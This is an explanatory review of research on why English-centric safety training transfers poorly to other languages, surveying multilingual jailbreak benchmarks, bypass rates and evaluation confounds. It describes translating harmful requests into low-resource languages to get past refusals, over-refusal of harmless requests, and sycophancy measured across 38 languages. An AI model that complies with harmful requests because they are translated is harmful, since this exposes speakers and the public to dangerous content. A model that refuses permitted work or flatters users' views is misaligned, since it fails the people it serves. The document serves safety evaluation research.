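# Why English-centric safety training transfers poorly to other languages and cultures

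## How AI models are trained to be safe, and why most of that work is in English

Safety training teaches an AI language model which requests to refuse and how to answer sensitive ones. Most of the examples and ratings used in this training are in English, but people all over the world use the finished model. Much of the protection for speakers of other languages therefore depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model shows behaviour it learned in one language in another language without training there. Researchers have known since 2023 that this transfer is uneven. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it in translation. This happens more often in languages with little digital text.

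### From raw text to a finished assistant

Developers build a chat model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. They adjust the network's parameters to make it better at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. More of this text is in English than in any other language. A few dozen other languages have a useful amount, and thousands have almost none. The resulting base model can continue a text in any language for which it had enough training data. It has not been trained to refuse requests, so it will continue a dangerous set of instructions much as it would a recipe.

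Developers next collect prompts (the requests that users type), pair each with a good reply, and train the model to reproduce the replies. For a harmful prompt, the good reply is a refusal or a safe partial answer. Few companies publish this material, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the datasets. The family's smaller reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million example prompts. Three safety datasets supplied 89,642 of them, or 4%. Another 98,597 came from Aya, a dataset that the developers included for chat and "basic multilinguality". None of the datasets is categorized as both safety and multilingual. The developers also filtered out examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values, so they selected for culture as well as language.

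Preference tuning comes next. The model trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the older version, human raters compare the answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's parameters to make the chosen answer to a prompt more probable relative to the rejected one. Whoever or whatever marks the pairs decides what counts as better. For its reasoning models, the Olmo team took the chosen answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small Qwen model, assuming that the large model's answers would be better. Of the 200,000 prompts in that stage, about 6% came from the safety datasets and 2% from Aya.

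The order of the stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which followed several open models across training checkpoints, describes OLMo 2's base model as being trained first on example answers, then with preference tuning, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before preference tuning and adds a final alignment stage. In *Olmo 3*, the reinforcement-learning data cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat but have no safety category, so that model's refusals must come mainly from the two earlier stages.

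Many developers also add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens incoming requests, outgoing answers or both for harm. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, notes that guard models such as Llama Guard were trained mostly on English data that reflect Western norms. Newer guard models cover more languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results on 14 public English benchmarks and a separate set of Chinese ones, but reports only a single average for the 30 languages in its benchmark of multilingual prompts. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier meant for 100 languages. Its developers grouped similar languages into clusters, picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each, and machine-translated the training data into those 13 languages. They rely on transfer to cover the other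 87.

### The terms that the research uses

The basic measure in this field is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Papers more often call it attack success rate, and sometimes jailbreak success rate or compliance rate. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports it alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Each number is misleading alone, since a model that refused everything would have a harmful-response rate of zero but be useless. Garbled or irrelevant replies, which become common in languages that a model handles badly, should count as neither harmful responses nor over-refusals.

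A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and labelled data to train on, and a low-resource language has little. Most authors who need a finer scale use the one in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, based on the number of labelled datasets listed in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which stands in for the amount of unlabelled text.

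| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers | Multilingual safety datasets with at least one such language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 7.7% |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion | 20.5% |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Swahili, Zulu | 19 | 300 million | 28.2% |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion | 48.7% |
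| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion | 69.2% |
| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion | 89.7% |

English is in class 5, and Swahili, with 18 million speakers in their count, is in class 2. The last column comes from Krasnodębska and colleagues and covers the safety datasets they reviewed. The classes are dated, and *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) criticizes them for overlooking whether a language is present on large web platforms or in the pretraining of multilingual models. Pretraining directly affects safety, because a model can transfer its refusals to another language only if it was trained on some text in that language.

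Safety test prompts can be translated word for word from English or localised, meaning rewritten around local institutions, idioms or customs. Neuwinger and colleagues built both kinds for 60 languages. They started from 200 English test prompts, translated the frame of each one, and varied only the things it refers to. One version has generic referents, another has a referent from the culture in question, such as a local organisation, event or institution, and a third has harmless referents to measure over-refusal. Localised prompts are much harder to produce in quantity, and they make up only 9,463 of the benchmark's 216,486 prompts.

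### How much of the research is in English

The best-known count of safety research by language comes from *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. All came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which they considered the venues with the most linguistically diverse work. They read and labelled the papers by hand, discarded the 28% unrelated to the safety of language models, and recorded which languages each remaining paper studied. If a paper did not name its language, they looked up its datasets. Two people independently labelled some batches of papers and agreed closely on whether each paper covered any language besides English (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

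Yong and colleagues' yearly counts add up to 169 papers on English alone, about 78% of the total, and 49 on another language or several languages. They describe a widening gap, and in absolute numbers it grew from 5 papers in 2020 (6 against 1) to 83 in 2024 (118 against 35). But the English-only share barely changed between 2023 and 2024, going from about 76% to 77%, because both kinds of research grew more than fourfold. The counts before 2023 are too small to show a trend in the share.

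Coverage of other languages is also thinner than the 49 papers suggest. Chinese comes second, with roughly a tenth of the attention English gets. Swahili and Telugu appear mostly in studies that test many languages at once, and Afrikaans appears in a single paper that covers about 30 languages. Such studies can include a score for Swahili, but they leave little room for examining what Swahili speakers would consider dangerous.

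Of the English-only papers, 50.6% also never use the word "English", whereas every paper on another language names the language it studies. Readers of the papers that don't mention English have to infer that the findings hold for English and may not hold for any other language.

Yong and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out machine-learning conferences and unreviewed preprints, and that its two keywords will miss papers that mention only toxicity or jailbreaks. Still, other reviews using different methods have reached similar results. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) examined 144 open safety datasets from June 2018 to December 2024 and found 113 of them (78.5%) in English only and ten in Chinese only. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each. The remaining 16 combine English with other languages, and the one with the widest coverage,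 at 106 languages, was machine-translated from English. Only six of the 144 contain examples of good conduct made for training, so a developer looking for ready-made safety training data in Swahili would have found very little.

The systematic reviews of 2026 cover the research that does go beyond English. Krasnodębska and colleagues found 111 languages in the datasets of their 43 studies, most often Chinese, French and Italian, and Indo-European languages appeared in 84.6% of the datasets. The last column of the table above shows how quickly coverage falls from class to class. It overstates coverage of the lower classes, since a dataset counts towards a class if it includes even one of its languages. Most of this work measures the problem without proposing a remedy. Of the 43 studies, 36 build or run benchmarks and 11 propose a remedy.

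For *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records and paid particular attention to African languages. They name only three benchmarks made for African languages, one of which deals largely with truthfulness. English was the most studied language in every category of research, even though they excluded English-only papers. Some of that is unavoidable, because multilingual studies normally include English for comparison. They also searched in English, so they would have missed work published in French, Arabic or Swahili.

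Companies' safety training is harder to observe. Yong and colleagues found 24 models with a published system report among the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Twenty of these offered wide multilingual support, but only five reported multilingual safety training and testing by simulated attack. Others may do such work without reporting it.

The imbalance persists for several reasons. Neuwinger and colleagues list the practical ones: native speakers who will write and judge harmful material are expensive and slow to recruit, machine translation misses the local context, and language models often refuse to translate or compose such material. Another cause is the reuse of older datasets. According to Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 drew wholly or partly on older ones, and the older ones were mostly English. Stanford University and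 the Allen Institute for AI published the most datasets, with 15 each, and the next three universities on the list are also American.

### Why an English refusal might work in Swahili, and why it might not

A model trained on tens of thousands of English refusals might also refuse a harmful request in Swahili, even if it has never been trained on a Swahili refusal. One set of parameters handles every language, and a model pretrained on enough Swahili may represent a Swahili sentence internally much as it represents the English translation. If safety training ties refusal to that internal representation, it does so for both languages. Even supposedly English text collections contain scraps of other languages, and Yong and colleagues cite research in which those scraps help explain how abilities transfer between languages. They also note that, in published experiments, training that reduces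 toxic or biased output often transfers to other languages, while refusal training transfers much less reliably, and that this difference remains unexplained.

The argument from shared representations assumes that the model was trained on enough Swahili text, which is doubtful for a class 2 language. Lemofouet and colleagues report that most studies trace weak transfer to uneven pretraining, and that models often break the words of underrepresented languages into fragments that carry little meaning. A model that only half understands a request has less information for recognising that it is harmful. But it may also be unable to give a useful answer, so poor comprehension does not always make a model more dangerous.

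Cultural differences would remain a difficulty even if the model's Swahili were perfect. What people count as harmful differs between cultures, and a model that learned from English examples has learned the harms that occur in them. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult accusing someone of Asian descent of having become Western. A model can know the word in every language of the region and still miss the insult. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore treat safety as depending on the model, the language and the culture. They argue that how well a model handles harms specific to a culture depends on how much it knows about that culture, and that transfer from English cannot supply this knowledge.

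Comparing translated and localised prompts helps to separate failures caused by language from those caused by local content. If a model refuses a prompt in English but complies with its translation, the cause is probably the language, unless the translation is bad. If it refuses the translation but complies with the localised version, the local content is a more likely cause. But most non-English test sets are translations, which can only show whether a model recognises harms from the English prompts in another language. Researchers who do include culture tend to give it little space. Krasnodębska and colleagues tried to unify the categories of harm across the literature and arrived at 17 sub-categories. Sensitivity to culture and region is one of them, alongside fraud, weapons and privacy, although culture also affects what people would put under several of the others.

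## How much less safe models are outside English

### The first measurements

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated safety systems, researchers found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of a set of dangerous requests in English. When they could try translations into several low-resource languages, it gave harmful answers to 79%.

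Two test sets from the same year measured the gap more systematically. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) began with a trial in 30 languages, where unsafe output became more common as a language's resources declined. Native speakers then translated harmful English requests by hand into nine languages, ranging from high-resource to low-resource, to create a test set called MultiJail. The paper tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in two situations. When a user asked in their own language, low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as high-resource ones. When a user was trying to defeat the safety training and could switch languages until one worked, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to nearly 100% of the requests and GPT-4 to 79.05%. Both 79% figures for GPT-4 therefore describe a persistent attacker, and the risk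 was lower for someone who asks once in the only language they speak.

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models in ten widely spoken languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. Its test set, XSafety, has 2,800 prompts in each language, 200 for each of 14 kinds of safety problem, including insults, crime, privacy and mental health. Professional translators corrected machine translations of the prompts in two rounds, changing 15.5% of the items in the first and 3.4% in the second. The table gives the share of each model's responses that were unsafe.

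| Model | English | Average of the other languages | Safest other language | Least safe language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.0% | 15.9% | Chinese, 8.1% | Bengali, 37.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | Russian, 14.1% | Japanese, 29.9% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 14.6% | 23.6% | French, 16.8% | Hindi, 36.5% |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | French, 9.4% | Bengali, 81.6% |

LLaMA-2-Chat did not support Arabic or Bengali, so its average covers seven languages. Every model was safest in English, even though 13 of the 14 groups of prompts came from a Chinese benchmark and most of the English prompts were therefore translations. If translation errors alone caused the gap, the models should have done best in Chinese.

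The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade the answers, and human annotators who checked 1,400 of its verdicts found 88.5% correct. An error rate of one in nine is too high to distinguish French from Russian, but it can't explain a jump from 1.0% to 37.4%. The choice of model mattered about as much as the language. LLaMA-2-Chat was nearly as unsafe in English as ChatGPT was, on average, in other languages.

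### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models, but a gap remains in many of the newer ones. In 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues tested an Olmo model on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Its harmful-response rate was 0% in English and 13.7% in translation. Both Apertus models they tested also did worse in nearly every language the requests were translated into. Google's Gemma did worse after translation on one of two test sets, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the few models that had a low harmful-response rate on HarmBench without also refusing many harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless requests.

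Averages over several models can hide most of the variation between them. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, tested GPT-OSS 20B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 280 prompts in English and five Indian languages. Student reviewers fluent in each language corrected the machine translations, and a larger Llama model graded the answers. Averaged across the three models, the harmful-response rate was 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi, about 10% in Marathi and Assamese, and about 22% in Gujarati and Kannada. But LLaMA-3-8B's rate exceeded 45% in both Gujarati and Kannada, while GPT-OSS 20B rarely produced harmful text in any language.

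In Shukla and colleagues' averages, 56.0% of English replies neither refused nor helped, the same share as in Gujarati and more than in Hindi (50.1%). These figures don't support their view that such replies are much less common in English and therefore show a breakdown of safety specific to the Indian languages.

The gap also appears in models that can use tools such as search. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten such models in seven languages and reports that only 2.0% of the answers given without calling a tool were harmful, compared with 24.5% for Gemma-4-31B in Igbo, a language of Nigeria.

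It is hard to say whether the problem has shrunk since 2023. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, on 75 HarmBench requests. The model gave no harmful answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were harmful. The paper compares this with the 79% for GPT-4 and considers the drop consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The comparison is weak because the models come from different companies, the requests differ, and the 79% counts a request as answered if it worked in any of several languages, whereas the 9.3% is an average over languages. Zero harmful answers to 75 English requests is also compatible with a true English rate of up to about 4%.

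### A test in 78 low-resource languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The study measures the bypass rate, which is the share of requests handled safely in English that get a harmful answer in translation. A plain harmful-response rate would also count requests that the model fails in English, where translation is not the cause. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 44 in Hausa, and 16 requests fail in both. Of the 80 requests handled safely in English, 28 (44 minus 16) fail in Hausa, so the bypass rate is 35%.

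The mean bypass rates, the shares of safe English answers that translation undid, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. These figures are for low-resource languages and don't indicate how the same models behave in French or Japanese.

The bypass rate also has a bias that a simple comparison of two languages does not, because it counts requests that go from safe in English to unsafe in Hausa but ignores those that go the other way. If a model's answers vary between attempts, some requests that it handled safely once in English would fail on a second attempt in English too. The rate would then be above zero even for a model that treated every language identically, so the figures depend partly on how consistent the models are.

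The failures were concentrated in certain language families, and broadly the same families came out worst for all ten models. These families may do worst because they have the least training data, but their order also tracked how often the translations were garbled, so we can't tell from it whether the cause is weak safety training or bad test material. Some models also did worse than others in particular families, and these differences were statistically significant and survived every control that Migone applied. They are better evidence about safety training, because a bad translation should handicap every model that receives it and so would not easily produce them.

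Migone also found that the models' ranking depends on how the rates are calculated. The study used three ways of restricting the count to requests handled safely in English. All three estimate the same quantity from the same answers, yet nine of the ten models changed rank between them.

The ranking of two models can depend on which requests are counted, as an invented example shows. Model A handles 90 of 100 requests safely in English but fails on 27 of those in translation, a bypass rate of 30%. Model B handles only 60 safely in English and fails on 15 of those in translation, a rate of 25%. B looks safer, but its rate leaves out the hardest requests because it had already failed them in English. Suppose we count only the 60 requests that both models handled safely in English, and 12 of A's 27 failures are among them. A's rate is then 20% against B's 25%, so the order reverses even though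 no answer has changed. A buyer who wants the safest model in Hausa therefore can't rely on a single ranking of this kind.

Migone has a commercial connection to the subject. According to a press release, he is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data (Welo Data, 2026). In November 2025 the company announced a study with almost the same title as Migone's paper, also covering ten models and 79 languages (Welo Data, 2025), so the two probably share data. The company's study used 210,000 model-prompt pairs, or about 266 prompts per model and language if it spread them evenly.

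Welo Data reported in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) that prompting in low-resource languages could make a harmful response four to five times as likely. For hate and discrimination, the rate of harmful responses rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several languages. Results were worst in the Niger-Congo language family, which includes Yoruba, Igbo and Swahili, and the Nilo-Saharan family, spoken mainly in parts of central and eastern Africa. The company also reported high agreement between its automatic grader and human experts.

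Welo Data stands to gain if developers decide they need more multilingual data, and it described the language-family pattern in its press release as "systematic, not incidental". Migone is more guarded in a later paper, conceding that garbled translation may explain much of the pattern. This makes the paper more credible, but researchers with no commercial interest in the results still need to confirm the headline rates.

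### West African languages and the institutes' joint test

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote the test requests directly in four Nigerian languages instead of translating them: Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The test has 14 requests per language, covering physical harm, poisons, targeted violence and harmful material presented as history or culture. Faruna ran them on Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers and very little digital text.

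The order is consistent with refusals weakening as training data become scarcer, but 14 requests are too few to establish this. Each request accounts for 7 percentage points, so Yoruba and Igala differ by about three requests. The paper also defines a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift as 1 − R_L / R_EN, where R_L is the refusal rate in the other language and R_EN the rate in English. For Igala the formula gives 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55, which is the rate in English minus the rate in Igala (90% − 35%). The other three values have the same problem. Faruna acknowledges that the measure, despite its name, contains no information about the model's internal states.

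Two features of the design probably enlarge the gap. The English requests were blunt, while the local ones had a culturally familiar setting, so the comparison changes the framing along with the language. The program that classified the answers also looked for standard English phrases of refusal, so a Yoruba refusal that used none of them would count as compliance unless it was shorter than 20 words. Faruna lists the classifier's weakness as a limitation, along with the fact that the requests reflect one person's knowledge of four cultures.

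Another test of Nigerian languages, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), gives less uniform results across six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o mini's harmful-response rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B each did 15 points worse in Pidgin than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a predecessor of the model that Faruna tested, was safer than in English by 7 points in Yoruba and 1 point in Pidgin. This doesn't refute the *LSR* result, because the prompts and the model version differ, but it makes it unlikely that Google's models in general lose a third or more of their refusals in Yoruba.

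Government AI safety institutes from several countries ran a larger exercise together in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the exercise, which covered ten languages and five types of harm with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Both people and an LLM judge assessed the answers, and the institutes used the human verdict when the two disagreed. Safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) and strongest against intellectual property violations. In most languages, refusals generally included reasons or an ethical alternative, so the models were not refusing merely because they failed to understand the prompts.

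"Slightly" is hard to reconcile with Migone's rates of 22% to 44%, but the two studies measure different things. The institutes compared how often answers were acceptable in each language, so a request that fails only in English offsets one that fails only in another language. Failures don't offset each other in Migone's bypass rate. Apart from English, Migone also tested only low-resource languages. The joint exercise graded answers more reliably, since people made the final decision on every answer they reviewed, and it is probably the better guide to what an ordinary user of a well-supported language will encounter. Migone's figures are more relevant to someone looking for the language in which a model is least safe.

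### What developers publish

Most of these results come from outside the companies that build the models. Yong and colleagues found that the companies' own system reports seldom describe multilingual safety work. The companies do discuss the problem collectively through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its issue brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), covers misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. The brief warns that the same output may be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, and says that more work remains on how cultural blind spots affect these risks.

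Outside groups are also producing tests that developers could run. The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, released in July 2026, contains 4,216 tests in eight African languages. Its organisers, the mobile industry association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi, selected them from more than 42,000 submissions. Swahili accounts for a third of the tests and Hausa for about a fifth. The published material includes no failure rates for any model, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*.

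### Failures that refusal tests miss

A harmful-response rate does not measure the harm a model can do while answering an ordinary question. Digital Trends' *AI has a safety problem nobody is ready for*, drawing on a report by the news site Rest of World, gives examples from machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Systems confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", and refusing to translate would not have helped the patient.

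Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the user believes, is another failure of this kind. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 38 languages with six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. The paper classed 19 of the languages as high-resource, 14 as low-resource and five, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, as "zero-shot", meaning that they are almost absent from the data developers use after pretraining. It also classed the 33 topics in its prompts, 17 as neutral, 12 as controversial and four as safety-critical, including illegal activities and substance use. With 150 prompts per topic and language, each model received 188,100 prompts, for a total of about 1.1 million.

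The models did not write any answers. For every prompt x, the researchers prepared one reply that endorses the user's view and one that disagrees or refuses, and calculated how probable the model finds each. The score of a reply y is the average log-probability of its N tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes):

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A prompt counts as sycophantic if the agreeing reply has the higher score, and the sycophancy rate is the share of such prompts. Dividing by N stops the longer reply from losing for its length alone. The method also avoids garbled replies.

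All six models were more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 12B showed almost no difference between high-resource and low-resource languages (−1.0 and +0.8 points). Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those languages, but neither model did well in languages that the training left out.

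The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was no smaller on safety-critical topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on safety-critical ones. Several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in zero-shot languages. A model that understood nothing might be expected to choose each reply about half the time, so not understanding the language doesn't obviously explain such a high rate. But agreeing replies tend to repeat the user's words, which language models predict easily, and this may raise their scores for reasons unrelated to agreement. The preference also doesn't establish what a model would write. These are fairly small models, some from 2024, and the results may not hold for the large commercial ones.

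The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, put eight prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian between 9 and 30 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and collected 800 responses. According to Israel National News, all four chatbots rejected antisemitic claims less effectively in Persian. The Persian answers often hedged or partly accepted a premise that the English ones rejected outright. In nearly every English answer, Gemini agreed that Iran spreads antisemitism, but it rarely did so in Persian. One prompt contained a derogatory Persian expression about Jews that has become common in everyday speech, and the Persian responses mostly treated that prompt as an ordinary question about politics.

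None of the prompts described in the news account called for a simple refusal, so a harmful-response rate would probably not have captured these differences. But the ADL chose the prompts and decided what a good answer was, and eight prompts on one subject cannot represent Persian in general. Part of the gap may also have little to do with safety training. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none, and Gemini referred to the war by name in English but wrote only about hypothetical events in Persian. The chatbots may have searched the web more often for English speakers, leaving Persian speakers with answers from older training data during the war.

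## How translation, comprehension and grading distort the measured gap

A model's harmful-response rate in a language depends on more than its safety training, although most of the studies above treat a higher rate in another language as a sign of weaker safety training there. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of a set of requests in English and 15% in Swahili. It may be less cautious in Swahili, but Swahili may also be harder for every model, or translation may have changed the meaning of some requests. The model may have misread others and produced nonsense that the judge mistook for help. The judge, usually another language model, may also be poor at Swahili. The choice of requests matters too, because some are much easier to recognise as harmful than others.

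These errors can also hide a real gap. If the judge overlooks harmful answers in Swahili, for instance, the model looks safer than it is.

### Separating the causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate these influences separately in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of exam marks. In their study, the models are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer.

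The researchers tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. They gave each configuration the 315 requests in MultiJail, a hand-translated test set from 2023, ten times in each of ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded each response from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (full compliance), or 0 if it was irrelevant or incoherent. The researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe and excluded the zeros. Zeros and missing replies together made up 0.7% of the data.

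They then modelled the probability of a safe reply as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The part in round brackets on the left describes the model, and the part on the right describes how hard it is to respond safely.

| Symbol | Meaning | Differs between |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | Models |
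| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) the model is in this language than in English | Models and languages |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Requests |
| γ | How much harder the language makes requests for all models | Languages |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict | Requests and languages |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Requests |

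In an example with invented numbers, a model has θ = 1 and a request has α = 1 and β = −1. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the sum is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the probability of a safe reply is σ(2) ≈ 0.88. In Swahili, with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2, the sum falls to 0.7 − (−0.8) = 1.5 and the probability to 0.82. If the request also has a τ of 0.8 in Swahili, the sum falls to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67. The model's harmful-response rate on the request is then 33% in Swahili, up from 12% in English. About 6 of those 21 points come from the model and the language, and the other 15 from something about this particular request in Swahili.

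The data alone can't show whether a language is harder overall (γ) or every request happens to be harder in it (τ). The researchers therefore chose the 40 prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages as anchors and held τ close to zero for them, which puts all the languages on a common scale.

τ is a remainder, so a high value only marks a request that needs explaining. The cause could be a bad translation, an unfamiliar concept or a confused judge. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor requests were harder to handle safely than in English even after allowing for the overall effect of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The language and the type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so most of it belongs to individual requests. The highest values clustered in concrete harms such as theft and weapons,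 and lower ones in more abstract harms such as discrimination.

To test the formula, Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.94 with τ and 0.89 without it, so τ captures something that recurs. For models from a company left out of the fitting data, the formula scored 0.83, lower than the 0.86 from looking up how often other models had handled the same request safely in the same language.

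Separating the causes changes which models look safest. When Zhang and colleagues ranked configurations by θ instead of harmful-response rate, 43% of the configurations moved at least ten places. Migone's rankings for low-resource languages were similarly unstable.

### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. The 22 were made up of all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok's harmful-response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. The GPT models fitted the older pattern better and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

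The figure of 22 counts the same models several times at different settings. With one setting per model, it becomes 6 of 16, still well above the one or two expected by chance if language made no difference. But some of these reversals are small. DeepSeek's overall harmful-response rate was only about 3%, so its ranking of languages depends on few answers.

Grok may have given fewer harmful answers in other languages because it did not understand the requests. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had a smaller model look for replies that showed incomprehension. It found them in 4% of Grok's Javanese replies and fewer in Swahili and Bengali. Leaving them out changed the rates of harmful answers by less than a percentage point, to 22.3% in English and 16.1% in Javanese, the next highest of the four languages they checked. However, the check counted every refusal as genuine, so it would miss cases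 where a model recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and replies from the reversed configurations themselves, and confirmed the pattern of detailed help in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language.

They also refitted the formula with each of the other nine languages as the baseline, and between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English. On a second test set, XSafety, the count was again 22 of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. This supports the claim that some models do worse in English but weakens the suggestion that particular companies' models always do.

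Other, smaller studies have also found that models are not always safest in English. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama was most vulnerable in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise by government institutes in which both models protected privacy less well in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The Canadian team that checked the Cantonese answers found that cases where only the Cantonese reply was acceptable were as common as cases where only the English one was.

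Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. They could not look inside the models because they tested only commercial services, which they describe as closed (although DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models). The results may not apply to the smaller open models that many developers build on. English speakers also wrote the MultiJail requests, and a request in natural English may work better than a stiff translation. The researchers reply that this should affect all models alike, whereas the companies' models differ. They describe the XSafety requests as English-written too, but most came from a Chinese benchmark, which makes their XSafety result a stronger answer than they realise.

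### What bad translations explain

Native speakers translated the MultiJail test set by hand, but 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations still had problems. Native speakers of those languages rated all 945 translations from 1 to 5, judging 40 poor or unintelligible and finding noticeable problems in another 66.

Translation quality nevertheless explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The native speakers' ratings had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01), and automatic quality measures had a weak one (about −0.10). Most translations are good enough, but the few bad ones raise τ sharply. Those rated 1 or 2 had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those rated 4 or 5.

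Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the most extreme values of τ. The Bengali version of a question about stealing a car asks about warming one up, and in another question illegal drugs became medicine. GPT-5.2 graded 57% of the replies to the Bengali car question as unsafe, although the question had lost most of its harmful meaning, so the error made Bengali look more dangerous than it was. A mistranslation could also make a language look safer, if it removes the harm and the judge correctly grades the harmless answer as safe.

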